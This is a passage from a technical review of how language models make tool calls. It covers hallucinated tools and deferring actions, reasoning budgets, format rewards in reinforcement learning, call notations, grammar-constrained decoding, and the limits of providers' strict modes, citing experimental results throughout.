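In one task, a user wants to download the translated document "for the job in the project" but identifies neither. The ordinary Llama model made up the identifiers `project123` and `job123` and then reported that it had found both. The Relign version tried to list the projects, but an access token was missing, so it consulted the user.

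Every model in this test, trained with Relign or not, received the same written rules. The prompt included a warning that the tools were limited, an instruction to check that the request contained the necessary arguments, and the action to take if something was missing. About half of the calls from the Llama and Qwen models without Relign training were still faulty, compared with 8.3% for GPT-4o. So the written rules were not enough for the small models. These models may have been unusually prone to ignoring the rules, because Xu and colleagues had first fine-tuned them on 5,000 tool conversations from a collection with few examples of tasks that can't be completed.

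Most of Relign's improvement came from its first stage, which shows the model how to use the new actions. For Llama, that stage alone reduced faulty calls from 50.8% to 23.4%, while DPO alone reduced them only to 46.1%. This is probably because DPO can only promote responses that appear in its training pairs, and a model that rarely defers produces few examples of deferring.

Giving a model a permitted way to decline, such as a deferring action, may well work better than forbidding it to invent tools. A prohibition makes an invented call less likely, but the model still has to write something, and most of the prompt is about calling tools. A deferring action gives it something else to write. Because the action looks like a tool call, a model that strongly tends to write calls can still write one while declining. The program can then act on it, for example by passing the question to the user,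 provided that any schema it enforces allows the action.

Neither study tests this explanation directly, because neither compares a prohibition with a permitted alternative on the same model. Relign's test also resembles its training, because nearly two thirds of the test tasks have a missing argument or unsuitable tools, the same two changes that Xu and colleagues made to the training data. On APIBench, a separate benchmark, the gains were smaller but consistent. When the prompt included the right documentation, Relign reduced Llama's invented or wrong calls from 9.3% to 6.5% on one part and from 7.8% to 3.2% on another, and accuracy rose slightly on both.

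In a later test, the benefit depended on familiar tool names. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with Relign and then changed the tools' names, descriptions or arguments. With the usual names, Relign reduced wrong tool choices from 22.7% to 14.6%. When the right tool had an unfamiliar name, Relign raised them from 50.4% to 55.2%, and the average error over six variations was one point higher than without Relign. Because a suitable tool was always on the list, the test gives little evidence about whether the model defers when it should.

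Qi and colleagues used the tasks with unsuitable tools from Xu and colleagues' benchmark, but did not test Relign on them. Any call in these tasks is wrong, and Qwen-3.5-9B, a 2026 model, made one in 37.4% of them. Qi and colleagues' method reduced the rate to 26.3% by strengthening the model's attention to the names and descriptions of the offered tools when its habits conflict with them.

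## Do response tags and reasoning templates improve tool calls?

Response tags help a parser find the call, but they also fix the order in which the model writes. The order matters because a reasoning trace can influence only the tokens that come after it. Suppose a response consists of a reasoning trace *r*, a tool name *n* and arguments *a*, in that order. Its probability is

*P*(*r*) × *P*(*n* | *r*) × *P*(*a* | *r*, *n*),

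where the vertical bar means "given". In the Oslo example, the thought "the user wants the weather right now" can make `get_weather` more probable than `get_climate` only if the model writes it before the name. After the call, it could only justify a choice already made. In the same way, a model that has written `get_weather` is likely to continue with arguments that suit that tool.

A reasoning template is stricter than a pair of tags because it also specifies what the reasoning trace must contain, such as the name of the chosen tool.

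### How much reasoning helps

Qi (2026), in *Brief Is Better*, varied how much three small open models reasoned before a tool call. The models were tested on 200 tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard, each with two to four tools to choose from. With a reasoning budget of zero, Qi prompted the models to give the JSON call immediately. With larger budgets, Qi prompted them to think step by step. A program cut the reasoning off at the limit, added a line announcing the JSON call, and let the model continue.

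The table gives percentages of the 200 tasks. The three error columns are for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Reasoning tokens | Qwen2.5-1.5B correct | Invented tool | Wrong tool from the list | Wrong arguments | Qwen2.5-7B correct | Phi-3-mini correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0 | 3.0 | 30.5 | 19.5 | 40.5 | 29.5 |
| 32 | 64.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 32.0 | 82.5 | 86.0 |
| 64 | 58.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 38.5 | 78.5 | 83.5 |
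| 128 | 51.5 | 8.5 | 10.5 | 29.0 | 36.0 | 74.5 |
| 256 | 25.0 | 18.0 | 28.0 | 27.5 | 18.0 | 66.5 |
| 512 | 22.5 | 20.0 | 32.5 | 23.5 | 14.0 | 57.5 |

All three models did best with 32 tokens. In a finer search on half of the tasks, the 1.5B model did best with 8 to 16 tokens, or about one short sentence.

The error columns show that the brief reasoning helped the 1.5B model choose a tool but made it no better at filling in the arguments. Without reasoning, the model chose the right tool in 63.5% of tasks, and 69% of those calls also had the right arguments. With 32 tokens of reasoning, it chose the right tool in 96.0% of tasks, and 67% of those calls had the right arguments.

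With 256 tokens of reasoning, both Qwen models did much worse than with none. In one task where all the offered tools were for weather, the 1.5B model chose the right one after 32 tokens, but after 256 it called `photosynthesis.process`, which did not exist. Qi concludes that long reasoning misdirects the model. When the prompt repeated the JSON instruction just before the call, accuracy at 256 tokens was 15%, compared with 22% without the reminder, so forgetting the format doesn't explain the drop.

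Some of the extra text, though, was probably not reasoning about the task. Both Qwen models filled every token budget, even 512 tokens, on questions that rarely need more than a sentence of reasoning. Qi concludes that the test did not push them past a natural stopping point. But the models may have finished the task and then continued with something else, such as another made-up task, which would explain a call about photosynthesis. Another of Qi's results fits this explanation. After 256 tokens of reasoning, the 1.5B model chose the wrong tool 28.0% of the time when it wrote freely, but never when a program restricted it to the offered names. If the reasoning had led the model to favor a different tool, the restricted choice should often have been wrong too.

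Phi-3-mini ended its reasoning early in 68% of tasks at the 256-token budget, and its accuracy stayed far above its score without reasoning.

A limit of 32 tokens is not good advice for current reasoning models, because the three models in this test date from 2024 and none was trained in long reasoning. A reasoning model ends its own trace, and its training rewards traces that lead to a right answer. Qi acknowledges that the best budget for such models may be well above 32 tokens. The tasks were also easy to reason about, since each needed one call and offered at most four tools.

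### Committing to a tool name first

Because brief reasoning mainly improved the choice of tool, Qi designed a template that starts with that choice:

```text
Function: [function name]
Key args: [argument=value, ...]
```

The prompt ends with "Function:", so the model should write a tool name next. It then lists the main arguments and writes the JSON call, using at most 30 tokens for the template.

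With the template, none of the 200 final calls named an invented tool, compared with 2.5% (five calls) for the 1.5B model after 32 tokens of free reasoning. Accuracy was about the same as with free reasoning of similar length, at 64.0% for both methods on the 1.5B model and 83.0% against 82.5% on the 7B model. Sixteen tokens of free reasoning did slightly better than the template on the 7B model (84.5%) and clearly better on the 1.5B model (71.5%). The template is only a prompt, so it cannot guarantee that a model will name a listed tool, although Qi describes it as a structural guarantee against invented tools. After "Function:", the 1.5B model wrote a name that was not on the list in 0.5% of tasks and the 7B model in 1.5%, though the final JSON happened to correct these errors.

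Qi also compared the template with software that forces a valid tool name. On the 7B model, the template scored 83.0% and the software 63.5%. Qi attributes the template's advantage to structured reasoning, but the software used a weak form of constrained decoding. After 32 tokens of free reasoning, it inserted the beginning of the JSON call and the offered tool name with the highest model probability. The model then wrote the arguments without any constraint.

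The inserted name was right every time, so all of the failures were in the arguments. In one of the three failures Qi prints, the model wrote malformed text where the arguments belonged, and in the other two it started writing a new request from a human user. Strict mode would block both kinds of output, because it enforces the schema for the arguments as well as the name.

Inserting the tool name also seems to have reduced accuracy. After the same 32 tokens, the 7B model scored 82.5% when it wrote the whole call itself, and it almost always chose the right tool. Inserting the name it would probably have written anyway lowered the score by 19 points. Qi attributes the drop to the unfamiliar context that the inserted text creates. The context could be unfamiliar because the same characters can often form several token sequences, and the program may have split the text differently than the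 model would have. The comparison therefore suggests a risk in inserting text into a model's output, but it doesn't show that a template works better than an enforced schema. Without reasoning, however, forcing the name raised the 7B model's score from 40.5% to 58.5%.

### Training a model to use its tags

A developer who trains the model can reward it for using the tags. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, trained small Qwen and Llama models by reinforcement learning to put their reasoning, tool calls and replies to the user in three separate pairs of tags. The format reward follows a simple rule:

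*R*_format = 1 if all required fields appear in the correct order, and 0 otherwise.

A second reward compares the calls with the right answer. It gives points for the tool names, the argument names and each argument value, and converts the total to a scale from −3 to 3:

*R*_correct = 6 × (points earned / points possible) − 3.

The Oslo call can score four points: one for the tool, one for the argument names, and one for each of the two values. A correctly tagged call for "Oslo, Minnesota" scores three, so its reward is 2.5 (1.5 for correctness plus 1 for format). The reward for the right call is 4. If the model writes "Now calling get_weather for Oslo" as an ordinary sentence, the reward is −3.

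The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares a group of attempts at the same request. For attempt *i*, it computes

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards,

and makes attempts with a positive *A*ᵢ more probable. If all attempts have the right tags, the format reward raises every *r*ᵢ by 1, the mean rises by 1 too, and the effect cancels out. The format reward can therefore teach the tags early in training, but has no further effect unless the model gets them wrong again. In Qian and colleagues' training runs, most of the improvement in format came within the first 30 steps.

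Other developers use variants of this rule. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) applies a similar all-or-nothing check to a model with roughly a hundred billion parameters. *Tool-R0* (2026) gives partial credit: 0.3 for the tag, 0.3 for content that parses, and 0.4 for at least one call with a recognizable name and arguments. *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives no reward if the model writes anything besides the call, and reduces the reward for valid JSON once the model has learned to write it. *MATCH* (2026) keeps the format reward small throughout. It gives no credit for arguments attached to the wrong tool, since a model could otherwise earn points for a useless call.

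Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2025), in *MCP Bridge*, tested the format reward separately. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with a reward for format, a reward for choosing the right tool, or both, and repeated each version with four training algorithms. The test had 300 tasks and scored only the names of the tools. The score, F1, combines the share of called tools that were right with the share of right tools that the model called. These are averages over the four algorithms:

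| Reward during training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 62.7 | 71.6 |
| Format only | 64.7 | 71.6 |
| Tool choice only | 59.3 | 67.8 |
| Both | 65.1 | 72.0 |

On average, the format reward alone added two points for the smaller model and nothing for the larger one. Each individual score has a margin of error of about five points, so the data are compatible with no effect on either model. Ahmadi and colleagues emphasize the best algorithm for each reward, which makes the format reward look stronger (67.1 and 73.4). A larger gain for the smaller model would make sense because it had more unreadable calls to correct. Before training, it produced no readable call in 21.7% of tasks, compared with 12.3% for the larger model.

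Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, tested the effect of requiring tags around the reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward of 1 if the call was exactly right and both the reasoning and the call were in their tags, and 0 otherwise. The model scored 84.8% on single-turn Berkeley tasks, compared with 81.9% when it was trained without the requirement for tagged reasoning. Most of the loss was on requests from real users. The tags may not have caused this difference, because a model that doesn't have to fill a reasoning field may also reason less. Reasoning contributed little in another of their experiments, where fine-tuning on examples with reasoning traces gave a score only 1.2 points higher than fine-tuning on calls alone.

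The two larger studies reached opposite results on partial credit. Zhang and colleagues found that it lowered their 7B model's score by one to two points, and suspect that the model learned to collect points for superficial features. Qian and colleagues found that smaller models did better with it. When they gave credit for correctness only if every part of the calls was right, the score of Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 46.2% to 36.7% and that of Llama-3.2-3B from 44.1% to 36.0%. The reason may be that, under the GRPO formula, a model learns nothing from a request if every attempt in the group gets the same score. An all-or-nothing reward has this effect whenever all the attempts fail, which happens more often with weaker models.

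Giving format too much weight in training can also do harm. Qian and colleagues normally give correctness a maximum weight three times that of format. When they made the two maximums equal, the 1.5B model's score fell from 46.2% to 39.5%. It did about as well as before on simple artificial requests that needed a call, but it correctly left unsuitable tools alone 16.4% of the time, down from 56.4%. Like the think-then-act training that made a 7B model invent more tools, this training led the model to make more calls when it should have made none.

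Qian and colleagues also tested longer reasoning without cutting it off, by adding a reward for longer traces. The models wrote more, but the 1.5B model's score fell by 13 points and the 3B Qwen model's by four, while the Llama model's rose by one. This supports the more modest part of Qi's conclusion, that longer reasoning doesn't by itself improve tool calls in small models.

### JSON, XML, Python and plain language

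Developers can also change the notation of the call itself. Johnson, Pain and West (2025), in *Natural Language Tools*, replaced JSON calls with a list in which the model marks every tool YES or NO. For the Oslo application, the output could look like this:

```text
Thinking: The user wants the weather at this moment.
Current weather - YES
Climate averages - NO
Assessment finished.
```

Across ten models and 6,400 trials, the list raised the share of correct tool choices from 69.1% to 87.5%. But the two conditions differed in more than notation. The list prompt told the model to think first and consider every tool, and the model only had to choose tools, because a second model would write the reply. The JSON version had none of these advantages. The tools also took no arguments, so the list didn't have to include values such as "Oslo, Norway".

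Somma, Plante and Premji (2026), in *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools*, repeated the experiment with 14 models and their own software. They report a smaller average gain, from 47.4% to 62.3%. The table compares the two studies on the models they share, listing accuracy with JSON first and accuracy with the list second.

| Model | Original study (%) | Replication (%) |
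|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86 → 92 | 80 → 82 |
| GPT-5 nano | 72 → 82 | 59 → 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 → 94 | 19 → 62 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78 → 95 | 70 → 90 |
| Kimi K2 | 40 → 90 | 68 → 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (partial data in the replication) | 83 → 95 | 82 → 48 |

Claude Sonnet 4 was 85% accurate with JSON in one study and 19% in the other on the same requests, so something other than the notation must have differed, such as the software that sent the requests or read the answers. The replication's average also includes failures that are weak evidence about JSON. Of its 755 errors with JSON calls, 627 came from Mistral-7B, which Somma and colleagues describe as having no built-in tool calling, and a Qwen model that returned an error in almost every trial. They scored both models as 0% correct. For the other 12 models, the average gain was 8.5 points. A plain list can help a model whose tool-call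 support is missing or broken, but neither study shows that JSON itself caused the other models' errors.

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* gives a fairer comparison of JSON calls and short Python programs for newer models, using 309 Berkeley tasks whose tools take arguments. Eleven of 14 models did at least as well with Python as with JSON. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 72.2% to 82.8%, and GPT-5.6 Terra from 73.5% to 84.1%, but most of the other gains were within the margin of error of four to five points. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.8% with both formats.

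Three models did much worse with Python. GPT-4o fell from 81.9% to 55.0%, GPT-4.1 from 81.9% to 62.1%, and GPT-5.4 mini from 79.3% to 55.0%. In multi-line programs, they wrote a backslash and the letter n instead of a line break, so the programs failed to run. The study attributes this to older model generations, but GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, both released before GPT-5.4 mini, did not have the problem. Python therefore prevents some kinds of malformed calls but introduces others, and which errors matter depends on the model.

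Python has a clearer advantage when a request needs many calls. With JSON, Claude Sonnet 5 stopped making calls once a request needed somewhat more than 70, but with Python it produced all 100 in the largest test. Python also did better by 18.8 points on chains of 12 or more calls. But the tools in that test returned no real results, so a model writing Python had to work out the intermediate values itself. The result is therefore weak evidence about agents that have to read a tool's result, such as the weather in Oslo, before choosing the next call.

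The notation used for tool descriptions affects how many tokens they take. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, reports that, compared with JSON, descriptions took 18.5% fewer tokens in Markdown, a light notation for formatted text, and 15.2% fewer in XML. The developers trained the models on all nine pairings of three description notations (JSON, XML and Markdown) with three call notations (JSON and two kinds of XML) so that the models would not depend on a single convention.

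They also found an error that could easily be mistaken for an effect of notation. Early versions of the software that converted the JSON descriptions left out or distorted some information, such as arguments that can have more than one type. In one evaluation, fixing these errors raised accuracy on single-turn Berkeley tasks from 74.65% to 76.98% across six combinations of notations.

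## How does constrained decoding rule out malformed calls?

Rules, templates and rewards can make malformed calls rare, but the model can still write one. Constrained decoding prevents this by giving zero probability to every token that would break the schema.

### From the schema to the next token

The program that does this is a grammar engine, and it starts work before the model writes anything. It converts the tool schema into a grammar, a set of rules for building every text that the schema permits. For the arguments of the Oslo call, the rules could look like this:

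```text
arguments = {"location": string, "unit": unit}
unit      = "celsius" or "fahrenheit"
string    = a quotation mark, other characters, a quotation mark
```

From the grammar, the engine builds an automaton, a simple machine that changes state with every piece of text it reads. The state records how far the output has got. For each state, the engine works out which tokens can still lead to a complete and valid call. If the order and spacing are fixed, some of the states are:

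| The model has written | What it may write next |
|---|---|
| `{"name": "get_` | `weather` or `climate` |
| `"location": "Oslo` | More characters, or the closing quotation mark |
| `"location": "Oslo, Norway"` | A comma, because the unit is still missing |
| `"unit": "` | `celsius` or `fahrenheit` |
| `"unit": "celsius"` | A closing brace |

Tokens rarely match these pieces exactly, so the engine also has to allow "cel" as the beginning of "celsius", and a single token that contains both a closing quotation mark and a comma. It allows the end-of-turn marker only after the last brace, so the model can't end its turn halfway through a call.

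At each step, the model computes a score *z*ᵢ for every token *i*, as usual. The engine then applies a mask, which changes the score of every forbidden token to minus infinity. If *V*ₛ is the set of tokens allowed in state *s*, the probability of an allowed token becomes

*p̃*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ), with the sum over the tokens *j* in *V*ₛ,

and the probability of any other token is 0. Unlike a written rule, a mask therefore excludes these tokens completely. Dividing by the smaller sum is called renormalizing. It makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1 again and keeps their proportions. The software samples a token from them, the automaton moves to its next state, and the process repeats. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that outputs generated in this way always belong to the grammar.

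A finite-state machine, the simplest kind of automaton, is enough for the Oslo call. But its only memory is its current state, so it can't check that brackets match when objects may be nested to any depth. OpenAI gives the example of a schema for a web page in which every element can contain further elements. OpenAI's engine uses a context-free grammar, which can describe such nesting. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used open-source engine that runs such grammars on a pushdown automaton, which adds a stack to record what the output has opened and not yet closed.

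### Removing an invented tool

Suppose a user asks the Oslo application about tomorrow's weather. The program offers `get_weather` and `get_climate`, but the model would rather call `get_forecast`, which doesn't exist. After `get_`, the probabilities might be:

| Next token | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| `forecast` | 0.60 | 0 |
| `weather` | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| `climate` | 0.06 | 0.17 |
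| All others | 0.04 | 0 |

The allowed tokens have a total probability of 0.36, so `weather` rises to 0.30 / 0.36, or about 0.83. The invented tool can no longer be called, although the model had rated it most probable. All of its probability goes to the two offered tools, and none to a reply such as "I have no forecast tool". A call to `get_weather` would return today's weather, so the malformed call has become a valid but wrong one.

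Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Fine-Tune, Decode*, were early to apply this method to tool calls. Their system, ToolDec, builds a finite-state machine from each tool's documentation. Each argument has a small machine for its name and another for its value. The model must pass through the machines for required arguments but can skip those for optional ones. The tool names form a tree where each branch is a token and each complete name leads to the machine for that tool's arguments. Zhang and colleagues built such machines for more than 16,000 tools.

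In one example, a user wanted Chuck Norris memes for a game night. ToolLLM, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use tools, called `gifs_from_humor_jokes_and_memes`, omitting the `search_` prefix from the tool's name. With ToolDec, the model had to begin with the first token of an available tool's name, and it wrote the correct one. The mask could correct this error because the right tool was available, unlike in the forecast example.

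ToolDec was tested on tasks that need more than seven tools on average. The table shows one of the two task sets. With "single path", the model makes one sequence of calls, and with "tree search" it can go back and try others. The pass rate is the share of tasks in which the model reaches an answer, right or wrong, within a limited number of steps.

| Model and method | Tasks with a syntax error (%) | Pass rate (%) |
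|---|---|---|
| ToolLLM, single path | 21 → 0 | 30.5 → 47.5 |
| ToolLLM, tree search | 44 → 0 | 64.5 → 69.0 |
| Mistral-7B, single path | 92.5 → 0 | 0 → 26.0 |
| Mistral-7B, tree search | 100 → 0 | 0 → 50.5 |
| GPT-4, single path, without ToolDec | 4 | 67.5 |

ToolDec eliminated the syntax errors of both models. Even so, Mistral reached no answer in about half of the tasks or more.

ToolDec also removed the syntax rules from the tool descriptions, which shortened them from 827 to 397 tokens per tool. A separate comparison suggests that the shorter prompt wasn't the main cause of the improvement, though it may have helped. For both models, enforcing the syntax improved the answers much more than describing it in the prompt did. Adding a description when the engine already enforced the syntax helped little.

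### What a mask can't foresee

A mask allows any token that leaves a valid ending possible, even if the model is unlikely to write one. This can distort the model's choices.

Suppose the application also has a tool called `get_sensor`, which returns raw readings in kelvin, and a user asks for the temperature in kelvin. The model begins a call to `get_weather` with probability 0.9. 90% of those calls would request the unit "kelvin", which the schema forbids, and the other 10% would be valid. The model begins a call to `get_sensor` with probability 0.1, and all of those calls would be valid.

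If the model wrote 1,000 calls without a mask, 900 would start with `get_weather`, of which 90 would be valid, and 100 would start with `get_sensor`, all valid. Here are the shares of each tool if a program discards the invalid calls, and if it uses a mask:

| First choice | Invalid calls discarded | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| `get_weather` | 90 of 190 (47%) | 90% |
| `get_sensor` | 100 of 190 (53%) | 10% |

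The mask doesn't affect the choice of tool, because both names are allowed. It acts only when the model would otherwise write "kelvin", and by then the only options left are Celsius and Fahrenheit. Discarding invalid calls instead of masking tokens makes `get_sensor` the more common choice, which suits the user better.

Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, give a formula for the difference. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability of the next token *y*, and Φ(*y*) the probability that the output ends up valid if the model continues freely after *y*. Discarding invalid outputs gives each allowed token the probability

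*p*(*y*)Φ(*y*) / Σ *p*(*y*′)Φ(*y*′),

with the sum over all allowed tokens *y*′. Masking leaves out Φ. In the example, the products are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for `get_weather` and 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 for `get_sensor`. The two methods agree if Φ is the same for every allowed token.

Nie and colleagues measured the gap between the two distributions on Qwen3-8B, using a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). It ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 for small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid outputs. It reached 0.996 for strings of balanced brackets, an extreme case in which the model without a mask would have written a valid string only about once in ten million attempts.

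The distortion is small for a model that usually writes valid calls. Neither method makes a valid output less likely than it was without constraints, so the two distributions must overlap by at least the share of unconstrained outputs that were valid. If a model writes valid calls 98% of the time without constraints, the gap between the distributions can't exceed 0.02. The distortion can be large only for models that often break the schema, and these models also need a mask most.

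### Proposed corrections

The simplest correction is to let the model write freely and start again whenever the output is invalid. This produces valid outputs in exactly the right proportions, but in the kelvin example it takes about 5.3 attempts on average (1 / 0.19).

In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed ASAp, a method that records each invalid output and lowers the probability of the steps that led to it. ASAp begins as ordinary masking and gradually approaches the right distribution. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that ASAp becomes slow when there are many different errors, because it has to discover each one separately.

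Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023) applied another approach, sequential Monte Carlo, to language models in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*. This method extends several partial outputs in parallel, drops those heading for a dead end and copies the promising ones. A small sum in the masking formula can warn of a dead end, because it means the model would hardly ever write anything that is allowed. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* with a sentence in which no word may exceed five letters. The beginning "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" breaks no rule, but the model can hardly continue it. They also found a way to estimate the sum without checking every token in the vocabulary.

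*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo instead. The method moves from one valid output to another and accepts or rejects each move so that the outputs appear in the right proportions in the long run.

All of these methods need extra computation for every request. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, do most of the work in advance. They let the language model write 1,000 outputs without constraints, then train a small model to predict from the automaton's state and the next token whether an output will be valid. They multiply the masked probabilities by this prediction, which is an estimate of Φ. On logical formulas and database queries, the better versions of their method reduced the distance to the right distribution by a factor of four to five on average. Decoding took at most 1.25 times as long as with plain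 masking, compared with up to 20 times for ASAp. They did not test the method on tool calls.

OpenAI's 2024 description of its own engine includes masking but none of these corrections.

### Constraining only the call

If an engine enforced the call's grammar from the first token, the model could not write out its reasoning or give an ordinary reply. Structural tags let the model write freely until it opens a call, and the engine enforces the grammar from there.

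*XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine that switches between two modes. In the first, it accepts any text but scans for certain tags. In the paper's example, the model writes "OK, I will call a tool" and then a tag containing `function=get_weather` in angle brackets. The engine then switches to the second mode and enforces the grammar for that tool's arguments. Once the call is complete, the engine returns to the first mode, and the model can write more text or open another call. The same mechanism can enforce OpenAI's harmony format, in which the channel marker determines what may follow.

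In Li and colleagues' tests of Llama models on Berkeley tasks, the engine raised the share of calls that fit the schema from 67% to 100% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 52% to 100% for the 70-billion-parameter model. They note that the guarantee applies only if the model produces a call. Structural tags therefore prevent malformed calls, but the model can still write its call as an ordinary sentence and never open the tag, which is a form of format drift.

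The choice of tag also affects whether the engine blocks calls to invented tools. If it starts constraining output only after a complete tag such as `function=get_weather`, a tag for an invented `get_forecast` tool doesn't trigger it and passes as ordinary text. If it starts at `function=` and then allows only the listed tool names, the model can't finish writing an invented name.

### What engines compute in advance

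Llama 3.1's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, and checking all of them before every step would be slow. For most tokens, however, the current position in the grammar is enough to decide whether they are allowed. For example, "Nor" is allowed inside the string for the location, whatever surrounds the string. Dong and colleagues' engine makes these decisions in advance and stores them for each position.

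Whether the remaining tokens are valid depends on the stack, so they must be checked while the model is writing. For example, a token made of two closing braces is valid only if two objects are open. With a JSON grammar, fewer than 1% of the Llama tokens (1,134) needed this check. Dong and colleagues reduced that number to 120 by also working out what can follow each grammar rule. They cut memory use from 160 MB to 0.46 MB by storing only the shorter of the accepted and rejected token lists.

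This preparation is harder for agents because the set of tools can change with every request. Li and colleagues simulated 100 requests, each with 500 tools drawn at random from 1,908. No two requests had the same complete grammar, but XGrammar-2 could reuse 95.6% of the smaller parts, such as the grammar for a single argument. It stores these parts separately and prepares the rest only when the model reaches it. In a test with realistic tool calls, preparation took about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than a second for the first XGrammar. In a full serving system, the constraints reduced speed by at most 6%.

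Commercial providers also prepare each schema once and keep the result. In 2024, OpenAI warned that this preparation could delay the first request by up to 10 seconds for a typical schema and up to a minute for a complex one. Anthropic keeps its prepared grammars for 24 hours after their last use.

An engine also has to account for how the model splits text into tokens. In *Guiding LLMs The Right Way*, Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2024) found that many methods make models significantly less accurate when the constraints don't match the model's tokens. For example, if a grammar accepts a comma only as a separate token, the model can't use its usual token for a quotation mark and a comma together.

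### What strict mode guarantees

Developers using OpenAI's or Anthropic's API turn on strict mode by adding `strict: true` to a tool's definition. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* says that the arguments will follow the schema and that the tool's name will always be one of those available. If a booking tool requires a whole number of passengers, Claude might write "two" or put the 2 in quotation marks without strict mode, but with strict mode it writes the number 2.

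When OpenAI introduced strict mode, it compared gpt-4o-2024-08-06 with enforcement, which scored 100%, to gpt-4-0613, which scored less than 40%. The models were released more than a year apart, and the newer one scored 93% without enforcement. So more than 53 points of the difference come from the change of model, and only seven from enforcement.

The two models differ in more than their training on schemas, so the figures don't show how much of the 53 points came from that training. Enforcement added seven points to the stronger model's score, but it would presumably have added more than 60 to gpt-4-0613's, bringing it close to 100% as well. Strict mode works for tool calls with gpt-4-0613, but OpenAI gives no score for that combination.

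### What escapes strict mode

Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists several cases in which the output can still break the schema, so Anthropic's guide to strict mode is too optimistic in saying that developers no longer need to check and retry tool calls. The table compares the limits in *Structured outputs* with those in OpenAI's 2024 announcement, some of which may have changed since.

| Limit | OpenAI (2024) | Anthropic |
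|---|---|---|
| Schema features | Supports only part of JSON Schema | Rejects recursive schemas, number ranges and string lengths, among others |
| Length limit reached | Output can be incomplete | Output can be incomplete |
| Refusal | Replaces the structured output | Takes precedence over the schema |
| Several calls at once | Calls may not match the schema | Not listed as a limit |
| Capital letters | Not listed as a limit | May differ from the listed values |
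| Size | Complex schemas take longer to prepare | At most 20 strict tools and 24 optional arguments per request |

A mask can't prevent truncation, because a call can be valid so far and still be incomplete. If the length limit stops the model after "Oslo, Nor", the parser receives a string with no closing quotation mark. A mask also lets the model keep adding characters to a string, which makes the call more likely to reach that limit.

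Developers have to leave unsupported features out of the schema or express them differently. Anthropic's engine can't enforce a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 10 passengers, so the booking example in its guide lists the ten permitted numbers instead. This would be impractical for prices, which have too many possible values to list. Support for other parts of JSON Schema differs between providers. For instance, Anthropic would reject OpenAI's web page schema because it is recursive.

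Capitalization is a more surprising exception. If a schema lists "Conversation topic 3", Claude may write "Conversation Topic 3", and the API reports no error. A program that looks for an exact match will not recognize the value, so Anthropic advises developers to ignore capitalization when they compare values.

Strict mode can also change the order of the arguments. Anthropic's engine puts required arguments before optional ones, whatever their order in the schema. If a developer adds an optional field for a short explanation, the model writes the explanation after all the required arguments, so it can't influence them.

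### When the server doesn't enforce the schema

With open models, schema enforcement depends on the server and the tool choice setting. The developer can require a particular tool, require any tool, or use the automatic setting, which lets the model decide whether to call one. According to an answer in the vLLM forum thread *Is guided decoding used during automatic function calling (--enable-auto-tool-choice)?*, vLLM by default enforces the schema only when the request requires a call. Under the automatic setting, it relies on the model to follow the schema.

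Structural tags make enforcement possible under the automatic setting too, and newer servers use them. NVIDIA's *Structural Tag (Guided Decoding for Tool Calls)* describes a system that turns them on by default but doesn't enforce the schema in every case. If a parser doesn't support structural tags, the system accepts the model's calls without enforcing their format. If the system can't build a tag for a schema, it may leave the model's output unconstrained under the automatic setting instead of returning an error. TensorRT-LLM, one of the programs that can run the model, ignores the tags unless the developer changes a setting. In all of these cases the request goes through normally, so a developer could wrongly believe that the server enforces the schema.

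Users of commercial services have raised similar doubts. A user started a 2025 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Strict mode does not enforce the JSON schema?*, about a search tool in strict mode whose calls usually broke the schema when the system prompt contained an invalid example. One reply suspected that the API had recorded the strict setting as false, and another blamed the option to make several calls at once. A third user could not reproduce the problem with gpt-4.1. The cause remains unclear, but a working mask blocks forbidden tokens whatever the prompt contains, so if the report is accurate, OpenAI's engine either wasn't enforcing the schema for those calls or had a fault.

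The proof that masking works applies to the method, so a server keeps the guarantee only if its engine implements the method correctly. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) presents a new engine and reports that others often crash or produce incorrect outputs. Li and colleagues found that the llguidance engine made the small model Qwen3-0.6B return empty outputs in one serving program. Both reports come from developers of competing engines, and newer versions may have fixed the errors.

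## Does constrained decoding make calls correct, or only well formed?

Even an engine without faults guarantees only that a call fits the schema. A useful call has to meet three more conditions, so there are four things to measure:

1. Schema validity: the call parses and follows the schema.
2. Correct tool: the call names the tool that the request needs.
3. Correct arguments: the arguments have the right names and values.
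4. Successful execution: the tool runs and does what the user wanted.

The call for Oslo, Minnesota, would run without an error message, so a tester measuring execution has to compare the outcome with what the user wanted. A correct call can still fail if the weather service is down.

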